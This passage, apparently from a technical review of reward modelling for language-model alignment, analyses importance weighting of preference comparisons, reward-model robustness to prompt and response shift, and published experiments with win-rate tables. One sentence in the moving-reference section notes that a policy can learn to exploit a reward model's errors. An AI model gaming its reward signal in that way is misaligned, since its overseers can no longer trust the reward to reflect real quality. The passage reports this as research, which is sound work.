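In a synthetic test, pairs chosen this way did almost as well as pairs chosen with knowledge of the best policy, while uniformly random pairs needed more labels. Choosing two responses according to their probability under the initial policy did poorly, and more labels hardly helped. This is close to what a team does when it samples two responses from π_1. In a second test, with 16 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, the design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with one published method and by 58–61% compared with another.

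They also applied the design to Anthropic's HH data, choosing 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses more often than did those of a model trained on the same number of arbitrarily chosen pairs. The advantage held at all three sampling temperatures.

Lee and colleagues, whose *Pointwise or Pairwise* compares learning from ratings with learning from their differences within a prompt, also show how much each method gains from more responses. For N_x prompts with N_a responses each, and N = N_x·N_a ratings in total, their upper bounds on the squared error have these forms, leaving out constants and logarithms:

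- Ratings: ε + (F² + F·R)/N_x + s²/N
- Differences: F²/N_x + (s² + F·R)/N

R is the largest possible rating, F is the largest score the model can give, and s² is the noise in the ratings. The error ε comes from the arbitrary offset for each prompt, which taking differences removes. Taking differences also means that the term F·R is divided by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts. With 100 responses per prompt, that term becomes 100 times smaller.

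For linear models, differences can be worse than ratings when informative pairs are rare. In one of their examples, each response is of a common or a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 1% of responses, only 1.98% of pairs contain one of each, the same share as in the style example. The other pairs give no information about the difference between the two kinds, whereas each rating is informative by itself.

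In their language-model experiment, Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on 800 prompts and used them to choose responses to 200 others. Three reward models rated the responses. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, fitting differences between ratings led to better choices than fitting the ratings directly, for all three reward models. With 512 responses, the shortfall from the best available response was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% smaller than with direct fitting. The method used every pair of rated responses and a squared loss. They leave the choice of pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss to future work, so the results don't show which pairs a team should ask people to compare.

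Using every pair also makes the number of comparisons a poor guide to the amount of data. The 512 responses form 130,816 pairs but have only 512 ratings. With importance weights, the effective sample size can be misleading in the same way. If people compare all 28 pairs of eight responses, and one response has a ratio of 50 and the others a ratio of 1, the product weight is 50 for seven pairs and 1 for the rest. The effective sample size is 7.9, but all seven heavily weighted comparisons involve the same response.

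## What have experiments measured at each level?

The practical benefit of weighting depends on how much a shift harms a reward model and how much of that harm the weighting corrects. Researchers have measured these two effects in separate experiments.

### Translating prompts and responses

LeVine and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 that changed prompts and responses separately. They took a published reward model and the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, and used automatic translation to put the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They kept the original labels. The table gives averages over the three languages, and calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy:

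| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

New responses cost 6.6 points of accuracy, and new prompts cost only 2.0.

The small loss of accuracy on new prompts may be weak evidence that a reward model handles them well. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in prompts, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. A reward model that often picks the better summary when the post is nonsense must be judging the summary largely without using the post. Such a model loses little accuracy when prompts change because it makes little use of them, and it might also approve a fluent summary of the wrong post. Accuracy also can't reveal the prompt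 offsets that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski studied.

The larger loss from new responses may partly come from the test. If translation blurs the difference between two summaries, the original label may no longer be right, and even a perfect judge would appear to make mistakes. LeVine and colleagues raise this concern about their heavily scrambled texts.

Translation had about the same effect as a 15% chance of changing each word. When responses were scrambled this mildly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. Under heavy scrambling, its confidence fell as well, and it was better calibrated than on the original English. Reinforcement learning changes responses gradually, so the results for mild scrambling are probably more relevant.

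LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the two scores alone, using −log(e^r(x,y) + e^r(x,y')). On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, this measure reached 73% for translated summaries and 63% for translated posts. Adding a constant to both scores changes the measure but not the Bradley-Terry loss, so the detector depends on a part of the score that training on comparisons doesn't determine.

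### Moving between datasets

Lin and colleagues designed cleaner tests in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. One test moves from Reddit posts to news articles, and the other has Llama 3 write new responses to the UltraFeedback prompts. They compared a separate reward model with the reward that DPO derives from a policy, both built on the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B. The separate reward model did better under both shifts.

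This result ranks two kinds of reward model, but the sizes of the losses under the two shifts aren't comparable. The prompt test uses human labels on summaries, while the response test uses GPT-4's labels on general requests.

Lin and colleagues also moved separate reward models between whole datasets, which changes prompts, responses and labelling together. Three of their datasets give these accuracies for Gemma-2B:

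| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

In the first row, accuracy falls by 19.7 points on HH-RLHF. About 12.4 of those points reflect the mismatch between training and test data, and the other 7.3 reflect a harder test, since even a reward model trained on HH-RLHF gets only 70.4% there. Comparing models down a column separates these two effects, which a comparison along a row mixes together. This mixing is a common weakness of tests that report only how far accuracy fell.

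In the middle column, training on UltraFeedback gives the same accuracy on Chatbot Arena as training on Chatbot Arena itself, although the prompts, responses and judges all differ. UltraFeedback is several times larger, which may make up for the mismatch. This matters for weighting because importance weights improve the match but reduce the effective sample size.

### Newer tests

These models are old. DeBERTa, the text encoder that LeVine and colleagues used, dates from 2021, and Gemma-2B and Llama 3 date from 2024. Later experiments use stronger models but divide the problem differently.

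*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them under token-level shifts, which change the wording, and domain shifts, which change the subject. Rewards derived from a policy, as in DPO, were less robust to new wording than explicit generative reward models, which use the language model's output to judge a response. The policy-derived rewards did as well or better when the subject changed. Robustness to one shift therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness to another. A new subject changes both the prompts and the responses, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

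*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) isolates the effect of prompts, but in instruction-following models, not reward models. It compared models trained on one distribution of user prompts with models trained on the test distribution. Across three natural kinds of prompt shift, the mismatched model lost an average of 73% of direct comparisons, whereas two equally good models would each lose at most half. The result held across model families and sizes. Since prompt shift can seriously harm a policy's performance, it is risky to conclude that new prompts are harmless because one old reward model dropped by only two points.

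*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. It then changed only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt and scored the same responses again. Scores were systematically higher for the white and male versions of the prompts.

Part of this difference is an offset for the prompt, which cancels when reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt. Another part, which doesn't cancel, is a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender that each response received under the prompt it was written for. For two responses, one written for each version of a prompt, swapping the attribute in the prompt changes the margin between them by twice the bonus, or about 0.18 points for race and 0.30 for gender. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a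 0.30-point change can move a predicted preference by up to about 7.5 percentage points. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning would reward the policy for tailoring its answers to the attribute. It measured scores and not accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the reward model scored the wrong response higher.

None of these three papers repeats LeVine and colleagues' comparison on a recent reward model. Doing so would mean measuring accuracy once for new prompts alone and once for new responses alone.

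### Raw product weights in two dimensions

The most direct evidence for corrections comes from the two-dimensional example of Ackermann and colleagues described earlier, the only experiment in their paper that uses raw importance weights. Three rounds of weighted refitting brought the policy close to the best possible reward, while standard training stalled early.

The example favours importance weighting in two ways. The true reward has dozens of peaks, so a network with four hidden units is badly misspecified and has much to gain from concentrating on the right region. The old data also cover every response the policy could produce. The responses lie in a square with sides of length 3, and the initial policy is a normal distribution around the centre with a variance of 0.7 in each direction, so its density in the corners is still about 1/25 of the peak. With language models, the reward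 model is far more flexible, and the initial policy may almost never write the responses that a trained policy prefers.

### Summarization and chat

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold reward model of eight billion parameters. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels for 278,496 pairs of responses from the initial policy. They then trained the policy in rounds of 100,000 samples, and between rounds they refitted the smaller reward model to the old comparisons with weights applied.

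The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the reference response in the dataset, in percent. The comparison includes DPO and its weighted variant, WPO. The standard method is PPO, except for the largest model, where it is GRPO:

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO or GRPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
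| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Three rounds beat the standard method in every row. The first row is the most reliable because it averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds. The 10.7-point difference is nearly six times its standard error. In summarization, PPO used the same 300,000 samples as three rounds, and two rounds used only 200,000 but still did better than PPO.

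The other rows come from single runs. The gain in chat was only about three points, and the third round slightly lowered the result for Pythia 1B. The largest gain was 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, but PPO scored far below DPO there, so the gain may partly reflect a poor baseline.

In the summarization task, two more rounds raised the result of a single run from 71.7% to 74.4% and then 74.9%. The procedure also adds little time. Calculating the weights takes about 10 minutes and a refit takes 42. Three rounds took 653 minutes in total, compared with 549 for standard training.

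Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that samples new responses from the current policy and labels them without people or the gold model. It reached 57.1% with Pythia 1B on summaries, below PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds. New responses with unreliable labels were thus less useful here than old comparisons with reliable ones.

### The moving reference

The procedure changes more than the weights. After each round, as mentioned earlier, Ackermann and colleagues also make the latest policy the reference for the penalty, and they reset PPO's value network, which predicts the average reward. They tested these changes separately with Pythia 1B on summaries, with one run each:

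| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between PPO and the full method, without any change to the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues note that ProRL, a method developed at the same time, includes the same change under the name "reference resets". Moving the reference helps because the policy can move further from its starting point in each round.

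That leaves 4.2 points for everything else. Some could come from combining the new reference with the resets, which the researchers tested only separately. Others could come simply from refitting the reward model. A new fit to the same comparisons makes somewhat different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old reward model may lose part of that advantage even if every weight is 1.

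Ackermann and colleagues tested whether the new reference simply amounts to a weaker penalty by varying the penalty's strength in standard PPO. A weaker penalty raised the gold score, but no setting matched the full method, either in its best score or in the score at a given distance from the initial policy. The comparison is more convincing because they didn't tune the penalty in their own method. It rules out a weaker penalty as the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the moving reference.

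### Weights raised to the power 0.001

In all the language-model experiments in the large table, the weights were almost equal. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in two ways. With P_1 for the probability of a comparison under the initial policy and P_t for its probability under the current one, their formula is

w = [P_t / (α·P_1 + (1 − α)·P_t)]^η, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.001.

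Mixing P_t into the denominator caps the ratio at 1/(1 − α), or 10. The exponent then pulls everything towards 1:

| Raw product weight | Exponent 0.001 only (α = 1) | Both forms of flattening (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| e^−100 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e^100 | 1.105 | 1.002 |

The weights in the main runs can therefore reduce a pair's influence by about a tenth when the pair has become extremely improbable, but they can hardly increase the influence of any pair.

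We can also work out from the exponent alone which pairs such weights target. As shown earlier, raising the product weight to a power η corresponds to drawing both responses from a policy proportional to π_1^(1−η)·π_t^η. If the logarithm of a response's ratio is roughly normal, that policy's divergence from π_1 is η² times the current policy's divergence. For η = 0.001 this factor is a millionth, so the target is practically the initial policy. Nearly all the comparisons remain effective because the weights make almost no correction.

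Such nearly flat weights have little effect in the example with three lengths. Full product weights of 0.22 and 4.5 changed the slope from +0.35 to −0.35, but flattening them to 0.9 and 1.1 only lowers the slope from +0.35 to +0.30. The exponent 0.001 would flatten the weights even further.

Ackermann and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for the exponent η. They say that η = 0.001 gives approximately the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. But their chat responses have up to 106 tokens, and the geometric mean for 106 tokens requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009. An exponent of 0.001 would suit responses of about 1,000 tokens.

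They also tried larger exponents, again with Pythia 1B on summaries, two rounds and one run each:

| Exponent η | α | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 72.2% |
| PPO | – | 64.4% |

The paper notes that every setting beats PPO, but the win rate doesn't rise with the exponent η, even though the tested values produce quite different weights. At a divergence of 20, the logarithm of the product weight has a standard deviation of about 9 under the same normal approximation, so the flattened weights typically vary by about 1% with η = 0.001 and by about 27% with η = 0.03. If the correction caused the improvement, we would expect stronger weights to help more, at least until their variance became a problem. The win rates also vary across settings by more than four points without any pattern, which is as large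 as the improvement that the ablation left for the weights to explain.

The table lacks a row for η = 0, where every weight is 1. A run with that setting would keep the moving reference, the resets and the refits, and remove only the weighting. Until someone compares it with the full method over several seeds, the results support the procedure as a whole but provide very little evidence about the effect of the importance weights.

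The experiments provide even less evidence about weights for the pair as a whole. Every comparison used two responses drawn independently from π_1, so the product weight was already the correct pair weight. No experiment tested a change in how responses are paired.

Nguyen and colleagues instead limit the variance by clipping the importance ratio in DPO at a maximum value, which changes only the ratios above it. They report that this reduces overoptimization. Clipping keeps more of the correction than an exponent of 0.001 does. However, the DPO loss also contains the penalty on the policy, so the gain may come from a better penalty as well as from better-matched comparisons.

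### How often to refit

Ackermann and colleagues found that refitting the reward model every 100,000 samples gave a higher final reward than refitting more often, and that refitting every 10,000 samples did much worse. Frequent refits should have worked better if weights keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes. They attribute the result to the value network, which is also reset at each refit and predicts poorly for roughly the first 20,000 samples. With short intervals, the policy therefore spends most of its training with an inaccurate baseline.

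Training with a method that has no value network, such as GRPO, could test this explanation, because it would remove the drawback of frequent resets. Ackermann and colleagues used GRPO only for Pythia 6.9B and didn't report results for different reset intervals with it.

### Labels without disagreement

The gold model's labels differ from people's choices because the response with the higher gold score always won, however small its lead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that leads by 0.1 points should win only 52.5% of the time.

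With such labels, no finite scores can reproduce the preference rates, because predicting a probability of 100% would require an infinite margin. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores, even if the losses have positive weights. Weights can still affect which pairs a limited model ranks correctly and which margins it increases first. But the experiment doesn't match the derivation, in which people's preferences have finite log-odds and the weighted fit approaches the best margins for the target.

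The labels also lack the noise in human choices. A weighted fit relies on fewer comparisons than an unweighted one, so noise would hurt it more. Ackermann and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and found that their method still beat PPO with less data, but DPO and WPO beat both when data were scarce. That test used nearly equal weights, so it doesn't show how raw weights would perform with noisy labels.

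The summarization experiment was repeated with GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, as both labeller and judge, to check that the results don't depend on the gold model. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, two rounds won 62.9%, and three rounds won 70.4%. GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever summary came first, so the final test presented each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties.

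This is good evidence that the procedure works without labels based on a single scalar score. But the experiment didn't include PPO with only the moving reference, so it can't separate the effect of the weights either. Using the same model to label and to judge also rewards any policy that learns that model's particular preferences.

### WPO on other models' responses

WPO beat DPO in only three of the six settings above. The margins were small in either direction, except for Pythia 1B on summaries and Qwen in chat. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent.

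Zhou and colleagues, who developed WPO, found clearer gains. They trained two larger models on UltraFeedback comparisons of other models' responses. They also built a second dataset from five responses by the initial policy and one by GPT-4-turbo to each prompt, with GPT-4-turbo as the labeller. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, after a correction for length. Each figure averages five seeds:

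| Model | Responses in the training data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Other models' | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Other models' | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Its own and GPT-4-turbo's | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Its own and GPT-4-turbo's | 44.2% | 45.8% |

The weights added between 1.6 and 5.6 points, while the second dataset raised the results of plain DPO by 17.3 points for Mistral and 16.0 for Llama. The comparison somewhat favors the second dataset, which also contains strong responses by GPT-4-turbo and labels from the model that defines the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues still acknowledge that weighting old data doesn't match the results of new data.

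The two papers may disagree because of WPO's correction for the model's confidence on each prompt, which makes different prompts count more equally. Most of WPO's gain for Mistral came from this correction. Without it, WPO reached 22.0%, only 1.4 points above DPO. Ackermann and colleagues used WPO without the correction, because the public code contained only that version, and it did not reliably beat DPO.

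Weighting also helped with three other loss functions. It raised Mistral's win rate from 25.0% to 29.4% with IPO and from 14.9% to 21.1% with KTO, but only from 21.5% to 21.9% with SimPO.

Zhou and colleagues then tested each of the weight's two factors alone. Weighting by only the losing response worked about as well as weighting by the product of both factors. Weighting by only the winning response did worse than the product and mostly worse than unweighted DPO.

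The failure of the winner's weight fits the earlier derivation, in which such a weight adds its own logarithm to the learned reward. DPO makes this error much larger because it divides the reward by β to get the change in log-probability, and Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.01. If one response has a weight 10% higher than another, a sufficiently flexible policy would add 9.5 to the difference between their log-probabilities, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 14,000. Training would therefore strongly favour responses to which the policy already assigns high probability.

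The experiment found no such harm when only the loser had a weight, even though the derivation predicts an equally large error with the opposite sign. This may be because training for one or two epochs stops far short of the large-sample optimum. The direction of the error could also matter, since a weight on the loser lowers the probability of the policy's most typical responses, which might keep the policy from becoming too narrow.

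Zhou and colleagues explain the result by how the update works: it raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. They think pushing the policy away from bad responses it would actually write matters more than reinforcing good ones it would write anyway. An importance weight can't represent this difference between the two responses because it is the same whichever one wins.

### IW-DPO with a mixed training set

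*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift* tests IW-DPO, which estimates the weight of a whole comparison from a small validation set, in three situations. Each training set mixes suitable and unsuitable data:

| Aim | Training data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless answers | Helpful answers, some harmful and some harmless | Helpful and harmless answers |
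| Answers about science | Science and science fiction | Science |
| Judgments that fit Indian culture | American and Indian labels | Indian labels |

IW-DPO raised the win rate over standard DPO by about 4% overall. It helped more in the first two situations than in the third, and it performed worse as the shift became more severe. The choice of statistical estimator made little difference.

Since the training data already include the target data, the weights mainly serve to separate them from the rest. If a fifth of the comparisons are suitable and the rest are useless, the ideal weights are 5 for the suitable ones and 0 for the others, and the effective sample size is a fifth of the total. As the mixture becomes more severe, fewer suitable comparisons remain, which would explain the declining performance. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025)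 studies a similar mixture, in which responses written by language models are mixed into a set of human-preferred ones, and trains for the human-preferred part.

This is easier than the problem in reinforcement learning, where the old data may contain almost no responses typical of the new policy. A simple filter trained on the validation set might also find the suitable comparisons, so it would be a useful baseline.

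We would expect the small gain with cultural labels, because neither version of the method reliably handles a change in labels, as shown earlier. But the gain may also be small because American and Indian labels agree on most pairs, which would leave little to correct.

### An experiment that would separate the weights

None of these experiments compares a prompt weight, a product weight and a joint pair weight on the same data. The test of WPO's two factors comes closest, but each factor describes a single response. IW-DPO uses one estimated weight for prompts, responses and labels together, so its gains can't be attributed to any one of them.

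A suitable experiment could use one source of 100,000 comparisons and three targets that each change only one thing. The first target would reverse the mix of prompt types, from 80% chat and 20% coding to 20% chat and 80% coding. The correct weights would leave an effective sample size of 31% of the comparisons. The second target would keep the same prompts but use a new policy. If its responses have 50 tokens and the probability of a typical token changes by about 10%, the product weights would leave about 37%. The third target would change the pairing. The source would pair lists with prose in 90% of comparisons, and the target would pair responses at random, as in the earlier example with two styles. The correct weights would leave 36%. Because the three percentages are similar, no weight would be much less precise than the others.

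Researchers would use a gold reward model to label the comparisons, but should draw each winner at random with its Bradley-Terry probability. They would then fit the same reward model with no weights, with each of the three weights, and with the correct weights shuffled among the comparisons. Shuffling keeps the variance of the weights but removes their connection to the target, so it shows how much unequal weights alone change the result. A reward model trained on new comparisons from the target would show the best result that weighting could achieve.

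When only the pairing changes, every prompt weight and every product weight equals 1. The theory therefore predicts that fits using either weight will be identical to the unweighted fit, and that only the joint weight can help. Repeating the experiment with a small and a large reward model would show whether any benefit from the joint weight disappears once the model can represent the gold scores.

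The first measurement should be the loss on the target's pairs, because it tests the weights directly. Training a policy with each reward model would then show whether a lower loss leads to better responses, if every run uses the same reference policy, resets and number of refits. If win rates vary between seeds by about 2.5 points, as they did for Pythia 1B, detecting a four-point difference with 80% probability takes six or seven runs per method.
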